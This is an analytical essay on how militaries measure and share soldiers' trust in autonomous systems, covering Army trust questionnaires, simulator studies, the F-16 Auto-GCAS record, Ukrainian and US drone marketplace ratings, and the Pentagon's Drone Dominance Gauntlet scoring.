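Mezzacappa and colleagues give the total number of participants as "over 80" in an online abstract that leaves out the demonstration and the live fire. The other four events had 80 participants in total.

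In the force-on-force exercise, unlike in Anderson and Mun's Marine Corps experiment, researchers followed the same people over time. Eleven members of one platoon rated their trust in an armed drone before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and again after the company's missions. If their trust fell between the end of training and the first missions, the training had probably left out something important about the drone. Researchers also spent a month with the soldiers and fitted them with audio recorders and body cameras, so they could later compare the ratings with what the soldiers said and did.

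At the live-fire event, researchers assigned 18 soldiers to three groups whose drones succeeded at different rates. This directly tests calibration, since soldiers whose drone often failed should end up trusting it less. The exercise stopped when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators zeroed its weapon and completed a round of practice. A future user would probably learn more from a log of those breakdowns than from the soldiers' average rating.

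The virtual environment used the same terrain, controllers and weapons as the live exercises. Its designers built in the difficulties and errors that soldiers and machines had run into at the table-top and force-on-force events. An army could use this method to let hundreds of soldiers safely experience a failure that one platoon met in the field. This comes closer to replacing operational experience than a trust score does. The main limitation is that designers can only include failures that somebody has already seen or imagined, and an enemy will look for others.

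Mezzacappa and colleagues recorded soldiers' performance and reliance in the virtual environment, but they don't report those results or the levels of trust from any event. They were still processing the data and said that future funding would support the rest of the analysis. They do report a problem with their questionnaire.

The researchers wrote a new questionnaire because existing ones cover automation in general and omit what matters in a firefight. With help from West Point, they asked soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as giving covering fire, watching a flank and avoiding friendly fire. They then ran a *factor analysis*, a method for finding groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If a questionnaire measures trust, the questions about trust should group together, with answers that rise and fall together.

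Three of the four groups of questions made sense: whether the machine follows the plan and works, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained favourable statements about trust, yet counted negatively in the model. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and suspect that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The small sample may also have contributed, because the three events in the analysis had only 67 participants and a few unusual answers can strongly affect the groupings.

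### TOAST, a questionnaire for operational tests

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Heather Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, is a shorter alternative. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) reports that TOAST has nine questions and separates users' understanding of a system from their view of its performance. It is short enough for a tired crew to answer between missions.

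Scoring understanding and performance separately is useful because low scores on each call for different remedies. If a crew understands a robot well but rates its performance badly, engineers need to improve the robot. If a crew rates the performance highly but doesn't understand the robot, it needs more training, because it may lose trust the first time the robot does something unexpected. But TOAST measures how well people *believe* they understand the system, and checking whether they are right would require a quiz.

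To validate a questionnaire like this, researchers check that the questions group as intended, that the scores agree with other measures of trust, and that people with higher scores rely on the system more. Wojton and colleagues called their 2020 paper an "initial validation", and Porter and Fealing followed it with another validation paper in 2022. Mezzacappa and colleagues cite both papers when they object that the data behind such questionnaires come mainly from civilians, or from young service members with little field experience. TOAST's validation therefore doesn't establish whether it works with infantry. The Armaments Center had experienced soldiers but flawed questions, so giving those soldiers TOAST alongside its own questionnaire would have been an easy way to learn about both.

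Another drawback of most questionnaires, including TOAST, is that people answer them after a mission or during a break. By then a soldier's trust may have risen and fallen several times, and she may already know how the mission ended.

### Ratings and heartbeats during a mission

CAE, a company that makes military simulators, tried to solve this problem by having people rate their trust while they worked. Hartzler, who also works with a branch of the Air Force Research Laboratory, led the first study. In it, 28 people, 11 of whom had served in the military, directed simulated drones to find and supply survivors of a tornado in Houston. Software recommended flight paths, and every three minutes it switched between good recommendations and poor ones, which could send a drone into smoke or out of the search area. Participants were prompted to rate their trust from 1 to 5 about every 30 seconds.

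Participants could accept a set of recommendations unread, reject it unread or check it first. Hartzler and colleagues treat these choices as signs of high, very low and moderately low trust, respectively. They compared each choice with the participant's most recent trust rating, so the rating came before the behaviour it was meant to predict. Participants accepted more recommendations unread when their ratings were higher.

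This is useful but limited evidence that a simple rating can predict reliance. Participants checked 81 percent of the 841 sets, rejected 96 unread and accepted only 23 unread. The statistical test also treated 749 responses from 28 people as if each came from a different person. One or two trusting people who accepted everything could account for much of the pattern. Hartzler and colleagues think people checked so often because they had time to, so checking is not always a sign of doubt, and a busier operator with the same level of trust might have checked less.

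Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between participants' trust ratings and their performance on the mission, where they found 87 percent of the survivors on average. This is not surprising, because trust should improve performance only when the software works well, and this software did so half the time. The benefit of trusting it during the good phases can be cancelled out by the harm during the poor ones.

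In CAE's second study, the F-16 simulator experiment, Scielzo and Lin compared trust with performance again. They used two measures, the rating that participants entered during the mission and a longer questionnaire that they filled in afterwards:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rating during the mission and questionnaire afterwards | 0.59 |
| Questionnaire and correct identification of targets | 0.41 |
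| Questionnaire and following recommendations | 0.48 |
| Rating during the mission and performance | Positive, but not significant |

Scielzo and Lin write in their discussion that both measures were related to performance, but their results support this only for the questionnaire. Even that relation may only reflect the quality of the advice, because they pooled missions with good and bad advice. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 80 and identifies 90 percent of targets when the advice is good, and rates it at 40 and identifies 50 percent when the advice is bad. Trust and performance would then correlate perfectly, but a person's trust rating would not help predict their performance once you knew which advice they had received. Participants had also seen reports on their own hits and mistakes before they filled in the questionnaire, so their answers could partly reflect how well they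 had done.

Physiological measures are appealing because they don't require asking people questions. Hartzler and colleagues recorded eye movements, pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance, but left the results out of their paper. Scielzo and Lin used a wrist sensor and lost much of the data, partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal. They were left with heart rates from only the pilots.

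The study compared pilots' heart rates within 30 seconds of each report on a target with their heart rates during the rest of the mission. The averages differed by 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, which is about 7 percent of the standard deviation (about 0.28). A difference that small could reach statistical significance only because there were so many readings. More importantly, good and bad news both counted as "trust events", so the study compared moments when pilots got news with moments when they didn't. The result doesn't show that heart rate can distinguish a pilot who trusts the drones from one who doesn't. A raised pulse in combat would be even harder to interpret, since a pilot has many reasons to be tense.

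### Trust that falls with use

Anderson and Mun expected experience to produce stronger trust than information does. McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found the opposite trend in simulated missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. Participants thought they were working with an autonomous teammate, but a person was secretly playing the part. Researchers use this *Wizard of Oz* method to study machines that do not exist yet.

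Trust in the autonomous teammate fell over time in low-, medium- and high-performing teams, and was lowest in the low-performing teams. Low- and medium-performing teams also reported lower trust in their human teammates, so some of the distrust may have come from the team's poor performance rather than anything the machine did.

A fall in trust can be a good sign if people began with unrealistic expectations, or a bad one if they overreacted to a few mistakes. To tell which, researchers need to compare trust with performance at each point. Most trust scales do not allow this, because a rating of 4 out of 5 does not correspond to any success rate. The post-mission questionnaire in the CAE studies comes closer, because respondents estimate the percentage of the time the machine behaves in a given way. If a drone succeeded on 78 percent of its missions, a platoon whose average reliability estimate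 fell from 95 to 80 percent was learning, while one whose estimate fell to 50 percent had become too pessimistic.

The trend also affects any score built from soldiers' ratings. A developer who collected the ratings on the last day of training could get a much better score than one who waited until the end of the exercise. Developers would therefore have to report how much the soldiers had used the system before rating it, just as they have to report the number of trials behind a success rate.

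### Passing one unit's ratings to another

None of these studies showed one group's trust ratings to a new group of users. After the force-on-force exercise, soldiers gave their feedback to developers and decision-makers, and Mezzacappa and colleagues mention no plan to pass it to the next platoon. The CAE researchers hope to use an operator's live ratings to adjust that operator's display, for example by showing more detail to someone who trusts the machine too much. The exercises already produce much of the data needed for a trust score, but nobody appears to have tested that use of it.

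The Army could run such a test in the virtual environment. It could give one group of new soldiers the ordinary briefing, a second group the briefing and the previous platoon's average rating, and a third group that platoon's log of missions and failures. Researchers would ask each soldier whether they would take the drone on a mission, then record when they relied on it and when they took over. The answers would show whether the rating affects soldiers' willingness to use the drone. Because the researchers would know in advance which situations made the drone fail, they could also tell from the soldiers' behaviour whether the rating or the log helped them decide when to rely on it.

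The log might well work better than the ratings. Ratings reflect the soldiers' luck as well as the machine's performance, as when one Marine team formed nearly the opposite opinion of two machines from everyone else. But soldiers may not read a log, and another soldier's opinion might persuade people who would not be persuaded by a table of failures. Results from the third group would show whether that matters.

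### Calibrated trust or wider use

Researchers who measure trust mostly want it to be calibrated to how well the machine performs. Hartzler and colleagues distinguish *disuse*, where people reject a useful machine and do too much of the work themselves, from *misuse*, where they rely on a machine that is not accurate enough. A programme that aimed only for wider adoption would have to count the decline in trust that McNeese and colleagues observed in their teams as a failure, even if the teammate deserved less trust.

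Advocates of adoption can reply that disuse also leads to deaths, and that waiting for perfect calibration means choosing to leave soldiers exposed. The White House memorandum similarly directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, on the grounds that AI can protect troops when agencies adopt it appropriately.

An unreliable robot can still reduce deaths in bomb disposal. Suppose a technician who walks up to a device has a 0.5 percent chance of being killed. Over 1,000 devices, the expected number of deaths is five. If a robot deals with 80 percent of the devices, technicians approach only 200 on foot, and the expected number falls to one. A robot that works only half the time would still cut it to 2.5. Technicians who refused the second robot because it was unreliable would be right that it often fails, but they would face twice as many expected deaths without it.

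The result depends on what happens when the robot fails. If a failed attempt disturbs the device and makes the walk five times as dangerous, the 80 percent robot saves no lives, because 200 walks at 2.5 percent also mean five deaths. If it makes the walk ten times as dangerous, using the robot doubles the deaths to ten. A campaign to raise trust would affect technicians the same way in all these cases. Technicians need an accurate account of the robot's failures to know which case applies.

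So the reply is a good argument against demanding high reliability before anyone uses a machine, but it does not justify making the machine look more reliable than it is. Advocates of adoption can make their case honestly by comparing the machine with the alternative. A technician who reads only that a robot works 50 percent of the time may leave it in the truck. Reading that it also halves the number of walks, and that its failures don't disturb the device, would give the technician a reason to use it.

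## What the record of fielded systems shows

The US Air Force's F-16 has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) that can take control from the pilot. When it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. It is meant to save pilots who have lost their bearings or passed out under heavy acceleration. Researchers tracked F-16 pilots' trust in the system from 2015 to 2018, far longer than the Army's exercises with armed robots lasted.

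### Why false alarms mattered so much

According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides from a society of air safety investigators, Auto-GCAS had been in development since at least 1983, and pilots resisted it fiercely even though it could save their lives. They had some reason to, since it can take control of the aircraft mid-mission and earlier warning systems had given false alarms.

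Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system, Auto-GCAS, well. Avoiding false alarms did the most to build these pilots' trust, followed by reliability in preventing crashes. The designers had ranked their goals in a similar order, with doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding a collision third.

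To learn when Auto-GCAS would interfere with pilots, its designers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The last possible moment for a recovery is when the hardest pull-up would just clear the ground. The designers called the time between the pilot's limit and that moment the *nuisance budget*. If Auto-GCAS acts only within that time, an alert pilot will already have pulled up and will never notice it.

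A trust score for Auto-GCAS would probably have featured the designers' aim of preventing up to 98 percent of the crashes in the historical record. That figure doesn't measure how often the system would take over needlessly, which was the pilots' main worry. Suppose one flight in 100,000 would end in a crash without the system, and the system takes over needlessly once in 2,000 flights. Over 100,000 flights, it would save about one aircraft and needlessly interrupt about 50 flights. A pilot who flew 2,000 times would expect one needless interruption and have a 2 percent chance of needing the system.

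Most pilots would then know Auto-GCAS only as a nuisance, however well it worked. When a machine acts only in rare emergencies, pilots can't judge its benefits well from personal experience and have to learn about them from other people.

### Pilots who trusted it without seeing it act

Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, slides from the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises three years of surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots:

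| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation. If so, about two-thirds of the pilots in the third year trusted the system even though it had never taken over for them. This is good evidence that other people's experience can make military users willing to depend on a machine.

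These pilots did have some experience of their own. When they flew with the system running, two arrows on their display moved together as the ground came closer, showing when the system was about to act. Their instructors also had them practise with PARS, a function that lets a pilot trigger a recovery deliberately, so they could learn how the manoeuvre felt without first being in danger.

The information that won pilots over was mostly stories. In the first year they knew little about the system, early errors caused confusion, and some units flew with it switched off. An article from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reports the system's first credited save, of an F-16 over Syria. Lyons describes the turning point as the second-year rescue of a student pilot, of which there was a video. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* recounts that the student, who was from an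 allied country, had passed out in flight. The Air Force later declassified the cockpit recording, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*.

False alarms damaged trust less than the test pilots' answers might suggest. In the first-year results of *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), pilots reported that activations had not hurt the system's reputation, and those who attributed its faults to hardware problems kept their trust. In the second year a new kind of nuisance activation worried people, but by the third year they understood it, could predict it and knew that a fix was coming. Explaining each fault seems to have protected trust in a way that a total score could not, because a total score doesn't include explanations.

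According to AOPA, Auto-GCAS had saved four lives when the video came out. If pilots had needed the system four times and it had worked every time, the evidence would show with 95 percent confidence only that it works at least 47 percent of the time, far below 98 percent. That is still enough to justify leaving the system on, provided it rarely interferes. The video could encourage pilots to do so, but it could also encourage them to fly lower in the belief that Auto-GCAS will always step in. The evidence does not justify that belief, which is the kind of overtrust that Lyons and colleagues warned about.

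The publicity was also one-sided. According to the Wright-Patterson article, researchers working to improve trust hoped for more press reports like the one about Syria. Reports of saves alone could build just as much trust in a system that failed to prevent half the crashes, so a fair account would also need to cover the failures.

### Why the F-16 record can't settle the cause

The pilots themselves credited the video of a famous rescue with the rise in trust, but several other changes over the same three years could each have raised trust without it. Engineers used the researchers' findings to improve the system, instructors added it to the curriculum, and more pilots experienced an activation.

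The samples also shrank, to 77 pilots in the third-year survey, just over half as many as in the first. Lyons's slides don't make clear whether the same people answered each year. If the sceptics had stopped answering, trust would have appeared to rise without anyone changing their mind.

The Air Force could have produced better evidence by showing the video to some squadrons three months before the others. Researchers could then have compared how often pilots in each group switched the system off. This would have measured reliance as well as opinion, and it would have cost almost nothing.

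### Star ratings from other units

Some armed forces now use numerical ratings to pass on other units' experience. In October 2025 DOT-Chain Defence, a Ukrainian online marketplace for weapons, began letting service members give the drones they had ordered a rating from 1 to 5. According to ArmyInform's *From now on, servicemembers can leave ratings and reviews for drones* (2025), they can also write about ease of use, build quality and resistance to interference. The Defence Procurement Agency (2025) says it added ratings because service members who had tried the marketplace in a pilot programme asked for them, so at least some front-line users want something like a trust score.

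The US Army opened its own drone marketplace in March 2026. Soldiers who have used an Army-approved drone can rate it from one to five stars, and the vendor gets the feedback almost immediately, according to Breaking Defense's *Army's digital marketplace for drones is officially open* (2026). Winkler (2026) reports in *Drone Marketplace goes live, expands functionality* that by August the marketplace had sold more than $750 million worth of equipment, and buyers could sort listings by rating as well as by price, range or endurance.

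A drone's "cleared" status determines whether a unit can buy it directly and without restriction; the stars have no formal role. A drone gets that status after Army assessors take it apart and inspect its cybersecurity. That inspection covers some of what Anderson and Mun left out of the HAL score. A buyer could still mistake "cleared" for evidence that the drone flies well.

These ratings are the closest thing in use to the experience-based proxy that Anderson and Mun had in mind, though they pool experience rather than do without it. They suit small attack drones particularly well because units use up many identical ones, so reviews can build up quickly. Reviews of driverless convoy trucks would build up far more slowly.

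Jamming shows the weakness of an average rating. Suppose two drones have these success rates, and 80 percent of the flights behind their ratings take place where there is no jamming:

| | Without jamming | Under jamming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone X | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Drone Y | 70% | 50% | 66% |

Drone X would get the better rating, but a unit facing heavy jamming would hit two and a half times as many targets with Drone Y. Written reviews that mention interference would help that unit more than the star rating, and separate ratings for jammed and unjammed flights would help it most.

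Orders may be a better sign of trust than star ratings, because units have to give something up to place them. On Brave1 Market, another Ukrainian platform, units spend points that they earn for confirmed hits on the enemy, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* that more than 400 units ordered over 500,000 drones this way in less than a year.

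A drone can be popular for reasons unrelated to its reliability. According to an explanation quoted by Forces News, the value of each target depends on the General Staff's strategy. Units therefore have a reason to order whichever drones hit the targets that currently earn the most points. The points also record only hits, so they don't give a success rate.

The sales figures don't show that ratings influence what units buy, because the marketplaces also made ordering faster and offered more choice. The US Army could test this by hiding the star ratings from a random half of its buyers for a few months and comparing their orders with the other half's.

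### Buying drones by rank

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program bases its orders on scores from a series of competitions called Gauntlets. It plans to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027.

At the first Gauntlet of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, in early 2026, military personnel had two hours of training on each drone before they flew it against fixed targets, some in the open up to 6.6 miles away and others in an urban setting. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* describes a score from 0 to 100 that combined results from the two missions with the operators' evaluations and an estimate of how many drones the company could produce. The British company Skycutter came first with 99.3 points, about 12 more than the American company Neros. Skycutter ranked third in the operators' evaluations, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's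 Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

After each mission the operators answered a set of questions. The programme's director, Travis Metz, says in Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* that the answers to one of them, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with every other piece of data. That question is close to a direct question about trust, and the result suggests that users can sum up a lot of experience in one answer. However, the article gives no figures for the correlations. Some of the other data were the same operators' answers from the same session, so one good flight could have improved all of them.

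The second Gauntlet followed in the late summer. Its rules appear in S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official call for entries:

| What counts | Who flies or judges | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying flights | Vendors' own pilots | Which companies go on, about ten per mission |
| Delivery of 120 drones on time | Government | Entry to the Gauntlet |
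| Finding and striking targets, including under jamming | Military operators | Part of the final rank |
| Ease of use, usefulness and how well the drone packs | Military operators | Part of the final rank |
| Supply chain and production capacity | Government, including inspection teams | Part of the final rank |

Long-range strike and close-quarters assault were ranked separately. First place in each earned a projected order of 8,000 drones, and each lower place earned 1,000 fewer, down to 4,000 for fifth. The Pentagon kept to this scale for the leaders. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*, reports orders for 8,000 drones from Perennial, which won the long-range ranking, and 14,000 from Neros, which came first at close quarters and third at long range.

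At $4,500 per long-range drone, a company loses $4.5 million in sales by dropping one place within the top five, and $18 million by dropping from fifth to sixth. The trials were large, but still too small to separate close competitors reliably. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that operators flew 1,858 sorties on 23 types of drone, or about 81 per type. If one drone succeeded 80 percent of the time and another 75 percent, and each flew 81 independent sorties with only success counted, the worse drone would finish ahead about one time in five.

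A soldier also can't tell from a rank how often the drone works. Perennial's drone came first among 11 long-range drones, which means only that the other ten scored lower. Perennial nevertheless announced after its win that its systems had "proved their operational reliability".

### How quickly the rankings changed

Of the nine companies that won places in the second Gauntlet, only three (Neros, Skycutter and ModalAI) had won orders in the first, about six months earlier. Three others had competed in it without winning an order, and three hadn't taken part. Skycutter fell from first overall to fourth at long range, and missed the top five at close quarters. A unit that used the March leaderboard to choose a supplier in September would have overlooked most of the new winners.

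Several things could explain the changes. Companies improved their drones between the events, the second Gauntlet ranked the two missions separately, and luck must have played some part. The second test was also meant to be harder, with jamming and loss of GPS, according to DroneXL (2026). Jamming may not explain Skycutter's fall, because its winning entry in March was the Shrike 10 Fiber (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*), a fibre-optic model, and radio jamming doesn't affect a control signal that travels through a cable. Officials had called the first leaderboard "a snapshot" and said it did not identify the best drones in the industry.

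The programme's figures suggest rapid technical progress, but some of the improvement between the first and second Gauntlets is due to selection. All 11 long-range types in the second flew 15 km, while only 24 percent of drones in the first reached 10 km. The rules for the second required every long-range entrant to fly at least 10 km in the qualifying round, so the weakest drones never reached the Gauntlet.

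Later events have tested one part of the March score, the estimate of production capacity. In August, Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that the winners were having trouble with deliveries. The second Gauntlet's delivery test is a stronger check because companies had to build real drones on a deadline. But its 120 drones are only 3 percent of the smallest order, and a company might find enough motors for 120 drones but not for 4,000.

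### Scores that vendors try to raise

When orders depend on a score, a vendor profits from raising it whether or not the drone gets better in combat, and can do so without cheating. The vendor might design its drone to be easy to fly after two hours of training, even if another design would perform better after a month. It might tune its software to the terrain and jammers of one test range, or build its trial drones more carefully than the thousands that follow.

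A machine can do well in tests and badly outside them even if nobody is trying to raise its score. Konaev and colleagues describe the investigations after one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in 2018. The software had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations, but it dealt poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as jaywalkers.

The rules of the second Gauntlet contain several safeguards. Military operators flew the drones after about three days of training. Vendors did not know the full scope of the scenarios beforehand and could not expect to help the operators during them. Each company's drones came from the same batch of 120 that it had to deliver on schedule. Winners that take more than five months to deliver their full order lose 20 percent of the price, and after eight months the government can cancel the rest. The Pentagon would do well to also pick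 drones at random from the later deliveries and fly them through similar scenarios, to check whether the trial drones had been unusually good.

The government also kept its scoring method for the second Gauntlet secret, although DroneXL had reported that the programme published the method for the first. Secrecy makes a score harder to game but also harder for soldiers to interpret. Officials could limit gaming and still help soldiers interpret the scores by keeping the scenarios secret until the trial is over, then publishing how many flights each drone made in each condition and how many succeeded. Vendors would learn something about that test, but officials could change the next one.

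Marketplaces need other protections. DOT-Chain Defence accepts ratings only from authorised users, which should stop a company's staff from praising their own product. This rule wouldn't stop a company from giving better service to units it expects to leave good reviews.

Since August 2026, units have also been able to order custom drones on Brave1 Market. They judge bids on technical data alone, without seeing which company made each one, according to the Ukrainian news report *Brave1 Market дозволив військовим замовляти дрони "під себе"* (InternetUA, 2026). If several bids fully match the specification, the lowest price wins an automatic auction. A unit that refuses to buy must give a reason, and both sides can file complaints.

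Hiding bidders' names guards against favouritism, but it also prevents the unit from using what other units know about them. A company whose last thousand drones failed under jamming looks the same as one whose drones kept flying if both promise the same specifications. Brave1 could keep the names hidden and still show each bidder's record, such as how many drones it has delivered and what share worked under jamming.
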